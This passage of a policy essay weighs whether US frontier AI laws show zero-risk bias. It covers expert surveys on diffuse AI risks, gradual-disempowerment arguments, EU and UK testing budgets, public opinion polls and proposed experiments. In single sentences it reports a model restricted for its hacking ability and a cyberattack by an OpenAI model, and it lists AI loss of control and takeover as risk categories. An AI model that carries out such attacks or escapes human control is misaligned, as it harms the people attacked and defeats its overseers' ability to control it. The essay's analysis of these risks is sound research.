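That is the only enacted rule in the essay that Zhang describes as zero-risk, but only its content ban is absolute. On discrimination and accuracy, the same article requires companies to take "effective measures". The ban covers calls to subvert the state, so it also serves political control, and its severity is little evidence of how officials weigh accidents or attacks. The California and New York laws require companies to publish their assessments and plans, and do not compare AI with any ideal. California's definition leaves out dangers that people could create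 just as easily without AI, much as Zhang recommends.

The charge applies better to what officials say in public. In spring 2026, after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was studying an order under which future models would be released only "after they've been proven safe", which nobody can prove for every use of a general-purpose model. But the order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to models, CSIS reports.

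### Four explanations for the pattern

American frontier laws consistently name weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leave out most diffuse risks. Zero-risk bias is one possible reason, but at least three others would produce a similar list. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk bias | Rules demand elimination, and support drops sharply for a bill that only reduces the danger | Rules that accept some remaining risk |
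| Ease of measurement and enforcement | Rules add a danger once a good test for it exists | Rules that name dangers nobody can measure and omit ones that are easy to count |
| Division of labour | Other laws cover the dangers that frontier laws omit | Large dangers that no law covers |
| Differences in severity | The named dangers have the highest expected harm | Omitted dangers that are larger than the named ones |

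Zero-risk bias explains the enacted laws poorly. Legislators who wanted to say they had eliminated a danger would probably not have chosen a duty to publish documents, and they weakened stricter proposals. The bias might still affect which bills people support. Researchers could test this by adapting the landfill problem, asking legislators to choose between a bill that eliminates one AI danger and a bill that prevents more harm by reducing several.

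Measurability matters to companies, since OpenAI made it a formal criterion, but it explains less about the laws. SB 53 names loss of control, which is among the hardest dangers to measure, and leaves out job losses, which are comparatively easy to count. An earlier federal draft, from which the FRONTIER Act grew, did cover job losses by requiring companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Enforcement better explains the single-incident rule, because a court can establish what caused one attack much more easily than what caused a gradual loss of public trust.

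There is good evidence that legislators address catastrophic risk and other AI harms in separate laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and bills, which address issues such as bias and discrimination. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that other states have considered rules for companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists as signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Someone who read only the frontier laws would greatly underestimate how much attention legislators give to other harms from AI.

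The coverage still has gaps. A ban on intimate deepfakes does not address the slow erosion of trust in news, and few of these laws deal with job losses or the concentration of power in a few companies. Federal law could also widen the gaps. The earlier federal draft would have suspended some state AI laws for three years. In an article carried by ArcaMax, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but objected that states already did far more on child safety and consumer protection. If Congress overrode state laws on diffuse harms and replaced only those on catastrophes, leaving diffuse harms out of federal law would be much harder to defend.

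Severity only partly explains the list, though it is the most natural defence. A biological weapon could kill millions, and people might be unable to reverse a loss of control. But SB 53 does not rank dangers by expected harm. It sets a minimum size for incidents without accounting for their probability, and its threshold of 50 people is far below the scale of the disasters that usually justify such laws. Severity also cannot explain why 51 serious injuries from a nerve agent would count when 500 deaths from a blackout would not. Marginal risk and existing rules for power companies better explain that difference.

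Recent events have also influenced Congress. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) attributes a remarkable change in the debate to the hacking abilities of Mythos. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill, unveiled after a cyberattack by an OpenAI model, that would let the government shut down risky models. By then, state legislators had abandoned the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. The hack's effect resembles the way Love Canal sped up the Superfund law, but the hack also gave legislators evidence of what models could do. If legislators were responding to the vividness of the attack, their interest should fade as memories of it do, even if tests show models becoming more dangerous. An alarming test result should influence them nearly as much as an attack if they were learning from the evidence.

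Which dangers a frontier law should name depends on both their expected harm and what the law can change. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, sort AI risks into five areas, including damage to the information environment and slow effects on employment and education. They recommend testing before release for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, and long-term monitoring for harms that build up gradually. A developer's safety test might reveal that a model can help make a pathogen, but it would reveal little about how many people will lose their jobs over the next ten years. Adding job losses to the risks SB 53 covers might therefore prevent almost none of them, even if the losses turn out to be large.

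## How large the diffuse AI risks are and where money and testing go

Critics who say that AI policy neglects diffuse risks are claiming both that these risks are large and that they get too little money and attention. A law's omission of a danger does not prove either claim. The main evidence on size comes from a survey of expert opinion and from arguments about how small harms could build up. The evidence on money covers only part of what governments, companies and charities spend.

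### What 272 experts estimated

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm 24 AI risks would do by late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

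The experts did this for two scenarios. If governments and organizations took no new measures against AI risks, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If governments and organizations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", only five risks stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The average estimates for some of the main risks were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with cost-effective measures |
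|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

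By these estimates, some diffuse risks rank close to the dangers named in frontier AI laws. Concentration of power ranks just below weapons and slightly above AI with conflicting goals, the category closest to loss of control. When all the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% included concentration of power. The estimates are too imprecise for a finer ranking, with a margin of error running from 15% to 28% for weapons and from 12% to 25% for concentration of power.

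The estimates also cannot be added together, because the categories overlap. A biological weapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between developers could be its underlying cause. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions such as an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, which is what eighteen independent risks of 10% each would imply.

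### What the $100 billion threshold does to the result

The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths. American nuclear regulators' figure for radiation implies that preventing a death is worth about $10 million. At that value, a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold of $100 billion. The financial threshold is about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year.

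Saeri and colleagues first used an even lower threshold of $10 billion. They raised it after a pilot test because some harms already exceeded $10 billion a year, and they cited research on the cost of cybercrime. The change left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round up or down.

A diffuse harm can cross the financial threshold without any disaster, since losses of $20 billion a year add up to $100 billion in five years. One panel member wrote that it would be hard to keep losses from biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year with cost-effective measures. Losses of that size would be close to a catastrophe on the study's scale, even if nobody died. Another expert gave the same risk a 70% chance of "substantial" harm, a 30% chance of "severe" harm and no chance of catastrophe.

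Two risks with similar percentages can therefore differ greatly in expected harm. Suppose a catastrophe from false information would cost $100 billion and one from weapons would kill a million people. At 12.8% for false information and 21% for weapons, the expected losses are about $13 billion and $2.1 trillion, a ratio of roughly 160 to 1. The gap would narrow or reverse if the experts who worried about false information were thinking of the collapse of democracy, but the percentages do not show which harm they had in mind. The top level also has no upper limit, so a million deaths and human extinction count the same.

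Estimates are much lower under stricter definitions of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments in which participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe. The two sets of estimates are compatible because far more events would meet the looser definition.

The experts may also be more worried than most of their colleagues. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through other participants, only 163 completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Some groups were small, with only 34 experts qualified to rate environmental harm. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take diffuse risks seriously, but it gives little support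 for any particular percentage.

### How small harms could become a catastrophe

Some diffuse harms could take much longer than five years to develop. Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe "accumulative" if a shock topples a society that many smaller disruptions have already weakened, and "decisive" if it comes suddenly, as in an AI takeover. According to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the disruptions in one of Kasirzadeh's scenarios include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights.

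An invented example shows why separate studies of such harms might miss the danger. Suppose a society has five essential institutions and can cope if one or two fail in the same year, but collapses if three or more do. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing in a year, the chance of collapse that year is 0.9%. If AI doubles each institution's chance of failure to 20%, the chance of collapse rises to 5.8%, nearly seven times as high. A researcher who studied only one institution would see only that its chance of failure had doubled. The effect would be larger if one failure made others more likely, as Kasirzadeh expects.

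The example does not show that real societies are close to such a point. Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to other research. Without knowing them, one can say that expected harm may exceed the sum of the separate harms, but not by how much.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower path that needs no final shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century.

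AI could weaken both kinds of influence if it became better and cheaper than people at most work. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not. As wages fell, people would have less to spend, so businesses would have less reason to serve them. A government that raised most of its taxes from AI profits would also depend less on its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and culture in favour of more automation, making the process harder to stop.

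In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but no longer influence how society develops. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people cannot meet their basic needs. Neither outcome requires an AI system that seeks power, or a moment when anyone loses control. If the argument is right, a diffuse risk could be as large as the worst named risk, and a law based on deaths in single incidents would not cover it.

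### Objections to the gradual accounts

One objection is that people would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that income which no longer goes to workers would go to owners, who are people, and that governments could tax AI earnings. The likely result would be extreme inequality, with a small group holding most of the power, rather than everyone losing power. The notes' guess, based on a couple of days' thought, is that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though developers can make AI do what they intend.

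Ownership may protect people less than wages do. Someone who loses their savings today can usually still earn a living, but in a fully automated economy they would have nothing to fall back on unless the state helped them. Even if the objection is right, much of the diffuse risk remains, including concentration of power, which was among the risks that worried the Delphi panel most.

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, counts only the feedback that makes matters worse, when people may resist through political movements or by refusing to use AI long before they lose all influence. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that extends current trends without expecting a reaction. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that economic pressure would spread into politics and culture and weaken those efforts. Neither side shows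 whether resistance or economic pressure would be stronger. Resistance could also do harm. Jedlička expects that the conflict over AI may cause some of the most serious disruption.

Timing matters more for setting priorities, because a risk can be large without being urgent. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests postponing work on gradual problems, on the grounds that people will understand them better once they begin and will have more capable AI to help. A sudden takeover would leave no time to learn after it began. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people's bargaining power will decline as the gradual problem grows. A strike, for example, achieves little once machines can do the strikers' jobs. Waiting is safe only if clear warning signs appear while people can still act on them.

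Those signs may be hard to read. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe someone who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every answer may be kind and reasonable, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But months of reassurance could make the person less willing to consider other explanations. If the person became isolated, it would be difficult to tell whether the assistant had caused this or whether the person had turned to it because they were already lonely.

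Research on social media has had similar difficulties. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, using social media was associated with better moods for some adolescents, worse moods for others and little or no change for the rest. An average across all of them could hide the group that does worse. The same uncertainty is a reason not to call these harms large, and Li and colleagues do not rank them above existential threats. They argue only that people should not take a harm less seriously because it is harder to see. Their explanation of why people neglect such harms partly resembles the availability heuristic.

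### Where money and tests go

The European Union provides an unusually clear breakdown of public spending by danger. Its AI Office sought contractors to help assess the risks of general-purpose models, in a tender worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the tender's six parts dealt with specific dangers:

| Danger | Budget | Share of the five parts |
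|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | €2.0 million | 25% |
| CBRN weapons | €1.8 million | 22.5% |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | 22.5% |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | 15% |
| Broader social risks | €1.2 million | 15% |

The three dangers that American frontier laws also name received 70% of this money. The last row combines many different harms, so any one of them probably received far less than cyberattacks did. Still, the European Union paid for some work on diffuse risks, and these sums are small for a government. A group led by the research organization FAR.AI won the three-year weapons contract, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The contract is worth about €600,000 a year.

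SecureBio, which will develop the biological tests for that contract, had already won an American government contract for similar work (SecureBio, 2026). An organization that has built such tests can probably build the next set more cheaply. Funders may therefore keep paying to test for dangers that already have tests, whether or not those dangers are the largest.

Britain spends much more through its AI Security Institute. DSIT, the government's science and technology department, allocates it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the following four years. The department's table gives only a yearly total for the institute, so it does not show how much goes to each danger. A separate announcement describes a £5 million fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* lists AI misuse and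 the protection of critical systems among the fund's subjects.

The institute has narrowed its work but still covers diffuse risks. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech when it changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025. But the research agenda the institute published that year includes AI's influence on people and the resilience of society, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

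Company testing seems to concentrate on named dangers. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) says that frontier developers typically assess capabilities related to CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Chin also considers gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk to be credible catastrophes. This description of company testing does not measure how much effort each subject gets.

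Counting the tests in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, would give a rough measure of where testing effort goes. But a count would give an automated quiz the same weight as a laboratory trial that took months. It would also miss companies' work after release, such as tracking scams or studying how people come to depend on a chatbot. Charitable grants also pay for much independent research on AI safety. The European and British figures include none of this company or charitable spending, so the overall division could be quite different.

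### Whether the mismatch amounts to neglect

An article in TechTarget argues that governments respond quickly to security threats and much less urgently to labour disruption and concentration of power. One reason it gives is that security threats fit the duties of existing agencies, while many broader harms have no obvious department in charge. The people it quotes mostly work for companies that sell AI products or advice on managing them, and it gives no spending figures. The European budget and Chin's description of company testing are nevertheless consistent with its argument.

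That shows an imbalance in testing, but not that moving money would prevent more harm, which is the criterion under the rule of equal returns. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work, what they would cost or how much anyone could reduce each risk.

The survey's two scenarios give only a hint of where money would do more good. The experts thought cost-effective measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 percentage points, and from concentration of power by 7. Suppose both catastrophes were equally bad. If both sets of measures cost the same, spending against weapons and cyberattacks would do slightly more good, but if the measures against concentrated power cost less than about three-quarters as much, they would be the better choice. The survey doesn't show how the costs compare, because the researchers described the measures only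 briefly and different experts may have imagined different policies.

Spending by other agencies makes a fair comparison harder still. Competition authorities deal with concentrated markets, and labour ministries pay for retraining and unemployment benefits. Saeri and colleagues say that such problems call for competition policy and labour protection more than for work by developers' safety teams, so their absence from an AI institute's budget is weak evidence of neglect. Named dangers also receive money from other agencies, such as the health and defence ministries that pay to prevent and prepare for biological attacks. A fair comparison would include other agencies' spending on both kinds of risk, but only the part that reduces the extra danger from AI. It would exclude unemployment benefits that predate chatbots, even if they will help people who lose their jobs to AI.

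Funding for diffuse risks could also grow without cuts to funding for named ones. Britain's institute is due to receive £306 million over five years. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, lowering its probability by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 deaths in expectation, at about £3 million each. American nuclear regulators accept a much higher cost per death averted. Nobody has shown that the institute achieves even this small reduction, but on this estimate governments may be spending too little on both kinds of risk.

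The best argument for moving some money now is that gradual harms need to be measured, and tests before release reveal little about them. Li and colleagues recommend following users and institutions over time, with comparisons that help separate the effects of AI from other causes. Such studies would be useful whether gradual harms turn out to be large or small, and they would test the claim that society can wait for clear warning signs. They need to start early because researchers cannot go back to record what people earned, believed and decided for themselves before AI became part of their lives.

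## What the public fears about AI and what it will support

Legislators respond to voters, so probability neglect among the public could distort AI policy even if officials weighed risks well. Polls and experiments mostly show that many people say they fear extinction but worry at least as much about everyday harms such as lost jobs and false information, which seem more likely to make them act. If the horror of extinction made people neglect its probability, they would instead react strongly to extinction and much less to everyday harms.

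### How worried Americans say they are

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults released in October found that 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

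The level of concern depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. Almost anyone who thinks extinction is possible could say yes to that. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked about any technology actually ending the human race, and only 41% were concerned. In the same survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development.

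Even very high concern would not show that people neglect probability. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, the expected death toll is 80 million, so strong worry would be proportionate. Answers to "How concerned are you?" also combine how likely people think an event is with how bad they think it would be. An older YouGov poll asked about likelihood separately, and the threats ranked somewhat differently. In that poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. But 25% said the same of an alien invasion, so "somewhat likely" may include some very small probabilities.

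Politics also affects the answers. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest figures, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups face the same danger, so a change in the danger alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried.

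Fear of extinction also does little to change what voters care about most. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and only about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding could explain that gap.

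This looks more like disregard than panic, and probability neglect can produce either. But voters may also think extinction is a long way off, or doubt that politicians can prevent it. Some may call extinction likely in a survey without really believing it.

### Jobs and children before extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Extinction was one of the six themes, so each person saw messages about it ten times on average.

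Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, so people were not rejecting every message about mass death. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk scored low because extinction is too remote from people's experience and because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations for AI.

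The method measures only relative appeal, so a message can come last and still persuade many people. Three messages are also a small sample of the possible messages on a theme. Most of the researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, and they were looking for messages that would do so, not measuring how people judge risk. A person who multiplied probability by harm might also choose a message about jobs over one about extinction, if they thought extinction was extremely unlikely or that a petition couldn't affect it. The result is good evidence against an overwhelming public reaction to the threat of extinction, but it doesn't show how people treat probabilities.

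Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when the news covered the death of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Harm to mental health is a diffuse risk, but one death gave people a specific event to react to. That fits the availability heuristic, so public attention does not always go to the dangers named in frontier AI laws.

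### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics of extinction warnings often say that the warnings distract from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

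Reading headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The main exception was in the May experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment.

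In June, participants also rated the likelihood and the impact of each kind of outcome separately. They thought existential risks were much less likely than immediate harms, but rated their impact about the same. This is almost the reverse of probability neglect, since people distinguished much more by likelihood than by impact. But the scale stopped at 10, so anyone who rated the impact of misinformation at 8 could rate the end of humanity only two points higher.

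Participants in the experiments could also worry about every danger at once, but officials have to divide a budget, and money for one danger may leave less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open how institutions set agendas and spend money.

People who have one worry about AI also tend to have others. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) modelled survey answers and estimated a 56% chance that someone who strongly believed that AI spreads misinformation would also fear that AI would become uncontrollable. The chance was 60% for people who thought current rules too lax and 29% for those who thought them appropriate. Many people may have a general attitude to AI that affects their answer about each danger. If so, a poll about extinction partly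 measures distrust of AI as a whole.

### Safety or innovation in seven countries

Asking people to choose between policies reveals more than asking whether they are worried. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants compared pairs of proposals whose features varied at random. Because everything else balances out on average, if people choose proposals with a certain feature more often, that feature must be the reason.

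Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. People picked about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation. This gap of 12 percentage points was about four times as large as the preference for governments over companies or for international over national rules. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China.

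A majority that favours safety by this margin is not demanding it however much innovation is lost. People also preferred safety about equally for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. If dread of mass death were driving their answers, the preference should have been stronger for war. But the proposals did not specify how much safety or innovation people would get, or how likely any harm was. People who thought AI risky preferred safety more strongly, but either a careful weighing of risks or simple fear would explain that.

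### What a stated probability of 50% means

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked attendees at a Harvard University event in March 2026 to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Attendees gave estimates before and after the event. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had co-written, then Kestin put counterarguments to him and the audience asked questions.

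Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40% to 60% range into the next one up. People who knew little about the subject changed most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

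These people had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Some may also have chosen the middle range, labelled "roughly a coin flip", to mean "I don't know". Before the talk, their average confidence in their estimates was 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% when asked a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded.

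Even before the talk, 93% of attendees also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Since 43% had put the risk below 40%, at least five in six of that group must have agreed. Their support therefore depended little on their estimate. This is consistent with probability neglect, but also with weighing expected harm, because a 5% chance of extinction would be enough to make prevention a global priority. To find out whether people use probabilities, researchers have to ask about a policy that is justified at some probabilities but not at others.

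### Demands to stop AI or keep it out

Some polls find strong support for absolute measures. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, reports that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the survey of 2,000 American adults. Extinction and AI replacing people were among the top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI, so fear of extinction has some influence on what they support.

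But support for stopping is much lower when people can choose a middle option. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The questions differed in other ways, but many people who accept a demand for proof of safety may want more caution rather than proof.

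Many Americans also want to exclude AI completely from some decisions that could never cause a catastrophe. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share who said AI should play no part ranged from 45% to 54% across decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Excluding AI would eliminate its mistakes but not those made by people, and the respondents may have cared more about who decides than about the number of mistakes.

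An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, came closer to testing zero-risk bias. It asked people whom they would trust to read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than humans. Most (81%) wanted both, which is sensible if each catches some of the other's mistakes, but 14% wanted only a human. Taken literally, that answer means accepting more errors to avoid relying on AI at all, though some of the 14% may not have believed that AI could be more accurate.

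Few of these polls mention a price. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development, but most people have only a vague idea of what they would lose from a slowdown. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill and to 12% if it would add $50. The first $5 reduced support by more than the next $45 did. Support for AI safety rules might fall in the same way if pollsters stated a price for them.

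### Testing for probability neglect

None of these studies varied the stated probability of an AI catastrophe to measure its effect on support for a policy, and none asked people to choose between eliminating one AI danger and a larger reduction in total harm. No published experiment appears to have done either, although the field is growing fast and one could exist. Both experiments would be fairly easy to run.

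To test for probability neglect, researchers could ask Americans about a law that would cost each household $20 a year for ten years and halve the chance of an AI disaster that would kill a million Americans. Half the participants would read that the chance over those ten years was 1 in 100, and the other half would read 1 in 1,000. With about 130 million households, the law would cost $26 billion. At the higher probability it would avert 5,000 expected deaths at about $5 million each, and at the lower one 500 at about $52 million each. The American nuclear regulator's figure implies spending up to roughly $10 million to avert a death. By that standard, the law is worth passing only at the higher probability.

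Half of each group would read a plain account of the disaster and half a frightening one, as in Sunstein's arsenic experiment. The results would have these meanings:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Support is much higher at 1 in 100, whichever account people read | People use the probability |
| Support is about the same at both probabilities, whichever account people read | People neglect the probability even without strong fear |
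| Support differs after the plain account but hardly at all after the frightening one | Fear causes probability neglect |

The experiment would need far more people than the arsenic studies had. Suppose the higher probability raised support by 12 percentage points after the plain account and by 4 after the frightening one. Researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of the four groups, or 4,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that for their last experiment.

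Participants might ignore the stated probability because they don't believe it. Someone who privately puts the risk at 20% would support the law in either group without neglecting probability. Researchers should therefore ask participants afterwards what they think the chance really is, or set the question in an imaginary country.

### Testing for zero-risk bias

A test of zero-risk bias has to separate the appeal of eliminating a danger from the dread that the danger inspires. Participants could choose between two programmes that cost the same. The weaker programme would prevent 20 deaths a year and take one of these forms:

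| Danger that the weaker programme reduces | Deaths per year before and after | Eliminates the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Poison attacks planned with AI | 20 to 0 | Yes |
| Poison attacks planned with AI | 40 to 20 | No |
| Bad medical advice from AI | 20 to 0 | Yes |
| Bad medical advice from AI | 40 to 20 | No |

In every version of the choice, the stronger programme would reduce deaths from the other danger from 100 a year to 70. Each person would see only one version.

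Zero-risk bias would lead more people to choose the weaker programme when it reduced deaths from 20 to 0 than when it reduced them from 40 to 20. If 35% chose it when it eliminated deaths and 15% when it didn't, about 20% of people would be choosing to save ten fewer lives a year in order to reach zero. Dread would lead more people to choose the weaker programme when it dealt with poison attacks, whether or not it eliminated them. The design would measure both effects, which could appear together.

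The instructions would also have to rule out good reasons for preferring elimination. Researchers should tell participants that both dangers threaten the same people, so that fairness doesn't favour either programme, and that the government would have to keep monitoring both dangers whichever programme it chose. Some participants might still choose elimination for peace of mind, so researchers should ask them why they chose it.

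## Deciding when nobody agrees on the probability of an AI catastrophe

Psychologists who test for probability neglect can tell participants how likely an invented disaster is, but legislators have no such figure for AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects estimates, from below 0.01% to above 95%, of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. People can neglect a probability only if they have one to use, so whether legislators can fairly be accused of this bias depends partly on whether any of these estimates is credible.

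### The case against using the estimates

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of the conflicting estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can justify a costly law. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of a reference class, meaning a group of similar drivers, but no past events resemble extinction by AI closely enough to form one.

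A tested theory can sometimes take the place of records of past catastrophes. Astronomers can use thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often a catastrophic one should occur, although nobody has observed one. There is no comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among people with strong forecasting records, the median was 0.38%, and a quarter gave figures close to zero.

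A forecaster's good record on other questions can't show whose estimate of catastrophic risk is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But the error hardly affects the usual scores, because few of the forecasts involve such small probabilities. Showing reliably that the other forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another.

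They also argue that a government cannot legitimately limit people's freedom without justifying it to them, and that a guess is not a good enough justification. They therefore reject restrictions on AI development but support measures that would help even if the risk were negligible.

Their criticism of the numbers is largely right, but it doesn't support everything they conclude. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and no reference class, theory or forecasting record supports that judgement either.

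### Governing without a reliable number

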